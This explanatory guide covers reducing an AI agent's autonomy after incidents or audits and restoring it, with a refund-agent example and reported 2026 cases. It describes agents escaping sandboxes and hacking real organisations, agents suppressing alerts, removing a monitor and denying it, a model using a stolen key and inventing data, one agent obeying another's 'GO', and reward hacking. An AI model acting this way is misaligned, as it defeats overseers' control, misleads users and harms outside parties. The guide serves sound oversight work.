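# Temporarily Reducing an AI Agent's Autonomy After an Audit or Incident, and Restoring It

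## What a temporary reduction of autonomy is

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. Temporarily reducing its autonomy means reducing what the agent may do, or how much it may do before a person must approve or check its work. The people responsible for the agent impose these limits after an incident or during an audit, state the conditions for lifting them, and use the time to find out what happened. Afterwards they restore the agent's autonomy, change the agent, keep some of the limits permanently, or take the agent out of use.

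A hypothetical example is an agent that handles refunds for an online retailer. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the agent reads the message, looks up the order and the delivery record, checks the claim against the retailer's refund policy, sends a payment instruction and emails the customer. To do this it holds two credentials (keys that let software into a system), one for the order database and one for the payment system. It may refund up to $200 on its own, but someone on the support team must approve anything larger. This is a standard use of agents. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a set of rules for governing agents, includes automated refunds within limits among its examples.

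### Capability, authority and trust

Capability is what an agent can do. The refund agent's model could issue a refund of $5,000 as easily as one of $50, and it could also cancel orders if it were connected to the warehouse system. Authority is what the agent's permissions allow it to do at a given moment, and with which systems and data. The refund agent, for example, may issue refunds of up to $200 using one order database and one payment account. Trust is how confident people are that the agent will use its authority well. Some organisations express it as a numerical trust score, but it remains a judgement, and people can trust an agent too much or too little.

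The oil company ExxonMobil already manages its AI agents' capability and authority separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes how the company rates each agent on two five-step scales, one for what the agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. An agent's authority can't exceed its capability, and reviewers may set it much lower after weighing the risk, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and how much the company is prepared to answer for. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could carry out the whole repair from a single instruction, but a supervisor approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other systems that use the same data. Another agent answers engineers' questions about oil-field equipment and only gives advice, because nobody can correct a wrong equipment size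 once the part is down the well. The company can move the data agent from supervised action to advice only, and back again, without reassessing its capability. The paper is ExxonMobil's account of its own deployments, and it shows that the separation is workable but not whether it reduces harm.

The distinction is older than AI. The law article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds it in the rules for people who act on another's behalf, and cites legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that a delegate may use a power for only some of the purposes it could serve.

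People's trust in an agent can change independently of the agent itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time; by 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. The longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas capability alone would have produced a jump with each new model. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so part of what looks like growing trust is a switch from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data cover one product that people use mostly for programming, but the problem is more general. In the refund case, a support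 manager who has watched ten thousand good refunds may feel confident in an agent whose instructions somebody changed last night.

An agent's authority can also lose its justification when the agent itself has not changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that its owner approved on certain assumptions about market conditions. A severe disruption breaks those assumptions, so the evidence for letting the agent trade alone no longer applies. Shajari would reduce the agent's authority, for instance to smaller positions or to recommendations only, and restore it when new evidence supports doing so, up to a ceiling the owner has set. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a framework for autonomous robots, instead calls for new tests or a redrawn operating area when the surroundings change gradually, rather than a cut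 in authority, because the robot itself has not got worse. For an agent that moves money, cutting authority first, as Shajari proposes, seems safer, because the agent could otherwise keep making payments such as refunds while it is being retested.

### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person must approve, check or take over, and it can vary independently of authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator, so it has a great deal of autonomy and very little authority. The retailer can therefore restrict its refund agent by lowering the $200 limit to $50, which cuts authority, or by keeping the limit and having a person approve each refund, which cuts autonomy.

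Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role that the user plays. In the following illustration, a support worker fills that role because the retailer's support team controls how the agent runs, even though the customer starts each refund case.

At level 1, the user is an operator. The support worker reads the complaint, decides on the refund and enters it. The agent helps when asked, for example by summarising the customer's order history. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The worker and the agent split the queue, with the agent handling lost parcels and the worker handling disputed returns. The worker can also edit the agent's drafts or take over a case partway through.

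At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but consults the worker on questions such as how to treat a customer who has claimed three times in a month. The worker can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no means of taking over a case. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent turns to the worker only when it cannot continue alone or when an action needs approval. The refund agent normally runs at this level: it issues small refunds on its own, and anything over $200 waits at an approval gate. At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent issues every refund, whatever the amount, and the worker can only read the log or press an emergency off-switch.

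Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability, and they propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may run. In an emergency, a company that built its agent without an approval gate cannot quickly move it from level 5 to level 4 and can only turn it off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that business agents often run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. An agent may have a stop control that its public documentation doesn't mention, so a company would do well to check before an incident.

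The index also gives some products a range of levels, such as 2 to 4 for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, so a company has to set the level for each task. Other scales number their levels differently. The Cloud Security Alliance's scale has four levels, and its level 3, which includes refund agents that act within limits and notify people afterwards, is close to level 4 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues. A manager who writes "lowered to level 3" in an incident record should also name the scale.

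### Reduction, suspension, permanent restriction and retirement

People speak loosely of "pausing" an agent, "rolling it back" or "shutting it down". ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders in which 74% said they had shut down or rolled back an AI agent for customer communications over governance failures. Sinch, a vendor in that market, commissioned the survey. Such cuts are evidently common in the refund agent's line of work, but the figure doesn't distinguish agents that came back a week later with tighter limits from those that never came back. The following terms distinguish these outcomes.

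| Measure | Purpose | End date | Who can lift it | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Contain a risk while people investigate | A review date, and an end once the agent meets its return criteria | The person whom the company named when it imposed the cut | It keeps working, with less autonomy or authority |
| Suspension (the strongest reduction) | Stop all work until a review | The end of the review, if the agent meets its return criteria | The same named person, after the review | It does no work; the company keeps its settings and logs |
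| Permanent restriction | Rule out a risk that the company does not expect to fix | None | Whoever has the power to accept a new case for lifting it | It works within the narrower limit |
| Retirement | End the use of this model or agent | None | Nobody; the company would have to approve a new deployment | It leaves service and loses its credentials |

Return criteria are the conditions, written down in advance, that the agent must meet before it regains autonomy. During a reduction, a worker might have to approve each of the refund agent's refunds until the team has explained a series of wrong payments. During a suspension, the agent would receive no cases. The retailer might permanently bar it from refunding gift cards because they attract fraud, and might retire it when a replacement arrives.

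A reduction with no stated procedure for ending it becomes permanent through neglect. Eide and Holt consider a company that sets a robot's authority by the worst reading ever recorded and has no procedure for resetting it. Sensors and evaluators make mistakes, so some bad readings are false. If one reading in a thousand is false, the chance of at least one false reading among *n* is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% after a thousand readings and over 99% after five thousand. Authority can then only fall, and over a long deployment it falls towards zero however well the robot works. They propose setting a single bad reading aside until a repeat reading or a check of its source confirms it, and setting a new baseline once the robot has passed new tests. Staff who expect every suspension to be permanent also have a good reason not to report the next fault.

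### What a reduction is for

The most urgent purpose is to limit further harm, because agents repeat mistakes quickly. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a large US retailer where an employee had used AI to automate customer emails. Because the instructions contained an error, over 18,000 customers received emails within six hours about refunds and cancellations that were not real. If the messages went out at an even rate, reducing the system's autonomy after half an hour would have spared about nine in ten of those customers.

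A reduction also preserves evidence. Investigators need the agent's instructions, settings, stored memory and logs as they were when the fault occurred. Shajari points to research systems that rewrite their own prompts and memory while they work, and such an agent may overwrite the state that produced the error if it is left running as before. Switching it off carelessly can also destroy evidence, because anything held only in working memory is lost. In the refund case, the retailer can first withdraw the payment credential, which stops the payments and leaves the program in place for someone to examine.

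Reducing the agent's autonomy also gives the support team time to find the cause. A burst of wrong refunds might come from an edited instruction, a model update, a delivery database that has started returning blanks, or customers who have found wording that gets the agent to approve refunds. Each needs a different repair, and on the first day the team may not know which it is dealing with. While the team investigates, a worker approves each refund, so customers still get their money, though this is slower and takes staff time. Because the measure is reversible and its drawbacks are fairly small, the retailer can act on suspicion, but it should have much better evidence before retiring the agent.

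### Why discipline is a poor model

The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately names its autonomy levels after jobs, from Intern to Principal, and has agents earn promotion or face demotion. The comparison with employment is useful for thinking about limited delegation, since firms routinely let capable people act only within set bounds, but it breaks down over sanctions. Suspending an employee works partly through lost pay, damage to reputation and fear of dismissal, and Shajari observes that agents do not respond to career or reputational incentives or face penalties as people do. An agent switched off for two weeks comes back with the same model and instructions, and will make the same mistake unless somebody has changed something. A developer can retrain the model, but that repairs the agent rather than penalising it.

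The severity of an incident is a poor guide to how long a reduction in autonomy should last. A seemingly minor error with an unknown cause may justify a longer reduction than an expensive error that engineers traced and fixed within hours.

Some legal scholars want incentives that act directly on AI agents. *How to Count AIs (2026)* argues that the law will need them once AI agents fill the economy, and that holding the humans behind each agent accountable will solve only a small share of the problems. But it says this approach depends on identifying distinct agents with stable, coherent goals. A retailer that runs forty copies of one model, and edits their shared instructions every week, would struggle to say which copy a penalty was meant to deter. *Governing AI Agents* finds limited, though growing, evidence that current agents pursue self-interest at all. Even if some do, that doesn't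 strengthen the case for treating a reduction in autonomy as punishment, because good behavior under threat is weak evidence of how an agent will behave once the threat is gone.

Incentives do work on the people around the agent if those people know who is responsible, but often they don't know. Entrepreneur also describes a survey by Wharton School researchers of more than 1,000 business leaders, who disagreed about who should answer for a serious AI mistake. About a quarter named the employee using the tool, about a quarter named that employee's manager, and about a quarter named the company's risk team. Around 10% named the vendor. A company that has not settled this beforehand will still be arguing about it while it is refunding customers.

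### The order of the procedure

The process begins when someone with the authority to reduce the agent's autonomy decides that an incident or audit calls for it, and chooses how far the reduction should go. Engineers then apply the reduction in every system the agent can reach and check that it holds. If the company has written rules in advance, software may do all this before anyone has looked at the case. Once the harm is contained, investigators look for the cause, and the agent's owner decides whether to repair the agent, restrict it permanently or retire it. An agent that will return does so in stages, on probation, which is a period of limited authority in which people collect evidence about its work and compare it with the return criteria. From the first hour, the company also has to tell the people affected, meet any legal reporting duties, and keep a record that would let an outsider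 judge the decisions.

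## Deciding to reduce autonomy after an incident

A company should decide in advance which events will lead it to reduce an agent's autonomy, because whoever first sees such an event will have little time to debate whether it counts. The list should include harm, near misses, actions outside the agent's permissions, false reports by the agent, tampering with records or monitoring, and serious alerts from a monitor (software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning).

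### Events that justify a reduction

Harm is the clearest reason to reduce an agent's autonomy, but it can take a long time to discover. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. They took credentials from its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

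In a near miss, the agent does something that would have caused harm if a control or luck had not prevented it. For example, the retailer's refund agent might send forty refunds to a stranger's account, which the bank rejects because the account is closed. No money moves, but whatever made the agent send the refunds remains. Such a failure can easily look like good news. *Durum ciddi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, describes how OpenAI searched its records after an incident in September and found earlier attempts by agents to contact outside services from closed training environments. Some of those services had replied with a fixed message that they had shut down, and OpenAI's monitor sometimes counted the reply as evidence that the agent had no internet access.

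An agent may act outside its permissions and also give a false report. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists a case that OpenAI discovered in May 2026. A model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed API key (a credential for an online service) and used it without authorisation. When it still could not retrieve the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. The invented figures are arguably more worrying than the unauthorised login, which will appear in an access log, because a manager who receives a plausible answer has no reason to check it.

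An agent that tampers with its monitoring can keep the company from noticing other problems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, both involving coding agents used by its own staff. In one, a researcher asked an agent to build tests from employees' feedback on Slack and told it not to post there while searching. When the monitor on this work stalled, the agent first decided that the instruction didn't cover safety alerts, then changed its mind and had them suppressed. A helper agent emptied the lists of people who receive the alerts, so the monitor kept recording problems but nobody was notified. In the other case, an agent removed the monitor from a system it was setting up and replaced the automatic test for the monitor's presence with one that required its absence. When the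 user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it.

A monitor alert may turn out to be any of these things or nothing at all, but it belongs on the list because it can arrive before any harm. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its newer monitors, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time, since OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve their detection of this kind of activity.

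### Severity grades

Responders also need to know how fast to act and what to do by default. A scale for the refund agent might look like this.

| Grade | What has happened | Default response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Harm is under way or could spread, the agent has left its sandbox, or monitoring or logs no longer work because of something the agent did | Suspend the agent and anything it has launched | 30 minutes from the alert, unless a responder shows that the alert is false |
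| Serious | The harm has stopped but nobody knows the cause, or the agent acted outside its permissions or gave a false report | Withdraw the authority involved and have a person approve the rest of the agent's actions | 4 hours |
| Moderate | A control blocked a harmful action, or several small errors share a pattern | Have a person approve each action of that kind | 1 working day |
| Minor | The agent made an isolated error within its permissions, and somebody has corrected it | Leave autonomy as it is and record the error | Weekly review |

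The 30-minute limit comes from a rule at OpenAI. The other limits are starting values, and each company should adjust them to how fast its agent can do damage. If an agent can cause losses at a rate *r* and the company can tolerate a total loss *L*, the company has *L*/*r* to detect the problem and complete its response. Suppose the refund agent handles 40 cases an hour. If every case ended in a wrong payment at the $200 limit, the retailer would lose $8,000 an hour. If it could tolerate a loss of $2,000, it would have 15 minutes.

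Responders should grade an event by the worst outcome the evidence has not ruled out, and lower the grade when they learn more. OpenAI gave neither of its October cases its highest grade, P0, which is the only one that pages its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work and attacked nothing, which supports the lower grade. But OpenAI does not know whether the agents failed to see why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade it. With the alerts off, the company also had much less chance of learning what else the agents were doing. Under the scale above, both cases would be critical until someone had reviewed everything that happened while the alerts were off or the monitor was absent.

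Reviewers can also miss a serious problem when it is spread across several reports graded as minor. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident involving the same server in early July did not know about the message board or realise how much it mattered. Whoever grades a new incident should search all earlier reports about that agent, including the minor ones.

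### Acting on weak evidence

The first decision comes before the investigation, so the person making it will rarely know what went wrong. Suppose three customers tell the retailer within ten minutes that they received refunds they never asked for. Someone may have edited an instruction that affects every case, or the three customers may have pressed the wrong button. The support team might need two hours to find out, and if the fault is widespread, the agent could pay out $16,000 in that time.

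The team can decide whether to pause the agent before it knows whether the fault is real. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of pausing. Pausing is better on average when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If two workers can approve refunds by hand for $60 an hour, and a general fault could cost $8,000 an hour, the threshold is 60/8,000, or 0.75%, so a 1% chance that the fault is real is enough to justify a pause. Nobody can estimate *p* precisely in the first ten minutes, but a rough guess will do when the threshold is this low.

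The threshold for reducing autonomy is higher when stopping the agent is dangerous. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database could leave records split between two systems, and stopping one that schedules hospital staff could leave a ward without staff. The company needs to work out a safe stopping point for such agents before an incident, because a responder who fears making things worse is likely to wait for more evidence.

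### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

Anyone who responds to alerts or supervises an agent's work should be able to stop it without asking permission. Stopping the agent usually does little harm and can be reversed, while wrongly letting it continue may do serious harm that can't be undone. If only a senior manager can stop the refund agent, and that manager is on a flight, the retailer loses $8,000 an hour.

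Nervous or careless staff may stop agents too often. At a laboratory, one mistaken stop could idle a training run that uses thousands of expensive chips. The company can limit the damage by requiring a senior person to review every stop within a few hours, and by tracking how many turn out to be unnecessary. It should accept some unnecessary stops, because staff are acting on as little as a 1% suspicion. It should also avoid penalising people for stops that were reasonable at the time, or they will hesitate at the next alert.

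One named person should have to see all the evidence and sign the decision to restart. OpenAI's handling of the early July incident shows the risk of restarting too soon. Agents had overloaded an internal server until it failed, so the security team blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day of the rebuild, and broke into Hugging Face three days later. The repair addressed the server's weaknesses, but the people responsible had not connected them with what the other team saw in May. Someone whose job was to ask every team for its evidence might also have missed the connection, but would have had a better chance of finding it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

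The person using the agent can decide on small interventions. OpenAI has described a monitor for long-running tasks that can pause a single session and alert the user, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that the user then reviews the case and chooses whether the model continues. This is quick, and the user knows what the task was for. It works poorly after a false report, because a user who asks the agent what happened may get another false answer, as the user in the October case did when asking about the missing monitor. For anything graded serious or above, the named person should work from logs that the agent cannot edit.

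The system should also verify that the permission to restart came from a person. During the July break-in, one agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's servers was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" on their shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

When OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it raises a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI first published this time limit on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and restated it eight days later in its account of the Hugging Face incident.

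In many incident procedures, the agent keeps working until people have investigated an alert and confirmed it. Under OpenAI's rule, responders pause the agent if they are still unsure after half an hour. This suits cases where the evidence is weak, because responders do not have to establish that the agent is dangerous before pausing it.

The rule also has gaps. Its time limit starts when the responders receive a page, and OpenAI separately aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging the activity, so an agent could run for an hour even if everyone met their targets. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it presumably never applied to the October cases, which were not graded P0. It also pages three teams and expects "those teams" to pause the activity, without specifying which person should do it.

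### The incident of 20 September 2026

The rule was about a month old when it failed. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to have no live internet access reached an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person from biographical clues. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape the company had reported since announcing its new safeguards in August. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. The 10:32 deadline in the table is based on the 30-minute rule and assumes that the page went out with the alert.

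| Time (a.m. unless marked) | Event | Time since first contact |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50:23 | The agent receives its first reply from outside | 0 |
| 10:02:11 | The monitoring system raises a P0 alert | 11 min 48 s |
| About 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert | About 15 min |
| 10:32:11 | The 30-minute limit expires | 41 min 48 s |
| 12:34:30 p.m. | Someone stops the run by hand | 2 h 44 min 7 s |

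Detection worked well. The alert arrived in under 12 minutes, and a person was looking at it within another three. In July, nobody had noticed the problem for a week. The run then continued for about two and a half hours after the person began looking, two of them past the limit. Because the alert was genuine, nobody could have shown it to be false, so under the rule the run should have stopped by 10:32.

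OpenAI explained in its incident report that an expected automatic shutdown never happened and that this left people unsure whether the run ought to have ended, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The responders may have taken the missing shutdown as a sign that the run was acceptable, or assumed that the shutdown was still coming. In either case, the automatic system made the human response slower than it might have been without automation. A company can guard against this by telling responders that if a run is still going when they open a critical alert, the automatic stop has failed and they should stop the run themselves. It should also rehearse the whole sequence. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI has begun testing its chain of alerts, and that a separate network detector, which might have confirmed the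 alert, did not cover this training environment.

The delay seems to have done little damage. After the first reply, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more questions, and it never identified the person. But at 10:32 the responders could not have been sure that the agent would do nothing worse. Containing an incident within an hour is possible, at least at a smaller scale. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers during its own evaluations of OpenAI models on 28 July, then stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within roughly an hour.

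After the September incident, OpenAI stopped work with its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

### False alerts and base rates

The alert of 20 September was true, but most alerts about rare events are false even when the monitor is good. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, and that one session in 10,000 is harmful. In a million sessions there are then 100 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is about 1,000. Responders see about eleven false alerts for each true one, and the probability that any given alert is true is

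90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8.3%.

Even if the monitor caught every harmful session, there would still be ten false alerts for each true one. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would help more, leaving about 100 false alerts against 90 true ones. Large developers face this problem at great scale. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents*, a news article, reports that the company's monitor reviews tens of millions of agent interactions. Ten million sessions under the hypothetical monitor would produce about 10,900 alerts, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 5,450 hours of staff time.

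OpenAI deals with this partly by having software investigate an alert before a person sees it. Detectors that need little computing power check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to reviewer models that need more. Investigative agents can then read the full transcript. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Suppose an added reviewer passes on 90% of the monitor's true alerts and 5% of its false ones. People then receive 81 true alerts and 50 false ones per million sessions, so an alert has a 62% chance of being true. But the reviewer also rejects nine true alerts, so nobody looks at those harmful sessions or at the ten that the monitor missed. The reviewer helps less if the same misleading passage in a transcript fools both it and the monitor.

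The probability that an alert is true depends heavily on where the agent is working. If one session in 100 is harmful, the same monitor produces about nine true alerts for each false one. That rate is conceivable in a laboratory that gives models hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI did in July, and there it makes sense to presume that an alert is true and stop expensive work. A retailer whose agent misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions would mostly stop harmless work if it did the same.

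The retailer's response to a single alert should therefore be cheap. Holding one refund while a worker spends five minutes checking it costs about $2.50 in wages. With an 8.3% chance of preventing a $200 loss, the expected saving is about $17, so the hold is worthwhile. Across a million sessions, the checks would take about 91 hours, or one hour for each harmful session caught. Suspending the whole agent for half an hour at every alert would be far worse. If the million sessions were spread over about two and a half years, the agent would be out of service for about 545 hours, and staff would soon look for ways to switch the monitor off because eleven of every twelve suspensions would be pointless.

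Several alerts close together justify a larger reduction in autonomy than a single alert does. At 1,000 sessions a day, the retailer should expect about one false alert a day. If false alerts are independent and evenly spread, the chance of three or more in a given hour is less than 1 in 80,000. Three at once could come from a harmless change, such as a new email template, or from an edited instruction that is making the agent overpay everyone. Because the retailer could be losing $8,000 an hour, the support team should require human approval for every refund before investigating the cause.

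## Reducing autonomy during an audit

An audit is an examination, scheduled in advance, of how an agent normally behaves. Nobody has shown that the agent is at fault. After an incident, responders reduce an agent's autonomy because they fear what it may do next. Auditors usually don't start with that fear, and reducing the agent's autonomy can change the behavior they need to observe.

Suppose the retailer sets aside four weeks in March to check whether its refund agent applies the refund policy consistently. The agent handles about 1,000 cases a day, and nobody has complained. If the support team hears about the audit in January, it may well revise the agent's instructions in February. That could improve the agent, but the auditors would be studying a version only a few weeks old. They should ask for logs and settings from before the announcement. These earlier records also help if the model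 behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

### Three audit designs

The simplest design is to leave the agent's autonomy unchanged and read its logs. The auditors see real cases involving real money, handled at the normal pace, and customers notice nothing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, shortly before release, misses risks that arise while the developer is already using it internally, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo tests AI models for safety risks and wants to do this deeper kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the point applies to the retailer too. Auditors who tested the refund agent on invented complaints, in a copy of the system, would not discover that a support worker approves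 everything over $200 without reading it.

Reading the logs does not stop an agent that is already causing harm. The agent may also change during the audit. If the team edits the agent's instructions every week, four weeks of logs cover four versions, and a sample of 400 cases contains only about 100 from each.

The retailer can avoid this by freezing changes. The agent keeps its usual authority, but nobody may alter its model, instructions, tools or permissions until the audit ends, so the findings describe an agent that is still in use. The retailer also has to ask the vendor to keep the model version fixed. If the agent writes its own memory, freezing that memory would change how the agent works, so the retailer should save a copy of it each day instead. A freeze also delays repairs, but some can't wait. If someone discovers during the audit that a certain phrase tricks the agent into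 paying, the retailer should fix the problem at once and record the time so that the auditors can separate earlier cases from later ones.

The most cautious design cuts the agent's authority until the audit ends. This limits the damage from a hidden fault and lets the auditors take their time. Its main drawback is that the agent no longer shows the behaviour being audited. If the retailer lowers the refund limit to $50, the auditors learn nothing about how the agent decides a $150 claim on its own. If workers approve every refund, the auditors can still read what the agent proposed, provided the system records the proposal before a worker edits it. But they won't see what the agent does after a payment, such as whether it pays again when the bank is slow to confirm.

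The retailer can measure part of this effect by assigning cases at random. It might send 90% of cases to a worker for approval, let the agent decide the other 10% alone, and compare the agent's decisions in the two groups. Over four weeks, the smaller group would contain about 2,800 cases. That is enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points in how often the agent grants a claim, but a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases would probably not appear.

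### Cutting authority before any finding

After a suspicious event, pausing the agent is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault, *p*, exceeds *C*/*H*, the cost of the pause divided by the harm it would prevent. During an audit, reducing autonomy also deprives the auditors of information. If that information is worth *I*, the threshold rises to (*C* + *I*)/*H*. Suppose there are no complaints and the chance of a general fault in the refund agent is 1 in 10,000. Having workers approve refunds would then save an average of 80 cents an hour and cost $60 an hour in wages, so the retailer should not reduce the agent's autonomy, even without counting *I*.

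If another shop reports that the same payment tool has been sending refunds twice, the retailer might raise its estimate of the risk to 1 in 20. The expected saving from reducing the agent's autonomy is then $400 an hour, which justifies the reduction before the auditors have found anything. Reducing autonomy is also justified when the agent could do something irreversible, such as deleting customers' records, or when the logs leave out part of its work, because the auditors could not notice the harm in time.

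Where possible, the company should cut authority that the auditors aren't studying. If the agent could also change customers' bank details, the retailer could withdraw that permission for March and still watch it decide refunds as usual. Once the auditors find signs of actual harm, they should grade and respond to the event like any other incident.

### Anthropic's freeze of April 2026

Anthropic has previously frozen the environments in which it trains its models. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Each task has an environment, which consists of the tools, files and scoring rules the model works with. In a flawed environment, the model can collect the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, and it may carry this behavior into later work.

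According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its reviewers could vet them. It had also found that some training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and each environment's owners tested and repaired it.

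A freeze on new environments is a good way to reduce a review backlog. If a company adds 100 environments a week and its reviewers can clear 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week. If the company adds none for four weeks, the same reviewers can cut the backlog by 320.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. It reinstated them only after repair, and each needed a new certificate before entering another training run. That figure includes broken tasks and wrong settings as well as reward hacking, so it doesn't show how many environments were teaching models to cheat.

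To test how much damage such environments could do, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments that had allowed reward hacking, then ran it through simulated security tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but a model trained on so many of them is an extreme case.

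During certification, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A company could also require a second reviewer to agree to each dismissal, which adds little work if most warnings lead to a repair anyway.

In the same month, Anthropic began a separate security effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. But Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners, and the next audit found problems there.

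### Anthropic's review of July 2026

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations to see whether Claude had ever reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. In these evaluations, the model has to find secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose environment Anthropic was using.

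Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on Thursday 23 July, reviewers found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. It contacted Irregular and the organisations on Monday.

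In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the company's systems. An experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

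Reading old transcripts was a good way to find these cases because the models had been working with the access that made the break-ins possible. Anthropic would have seen none of these break-ins if it had first disconnected the environments and then watched new runs. Stopping the evaluations on 23 July hardly hindered the audit, since the evidence was already on file, and no customer lost a service. Anthropic was therefore right to stop on suspicion, a day before it had confirmed anything, and could reasonably have stopped earlier, when it read OpenAI's disclosure.

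The review covered 141,006 runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

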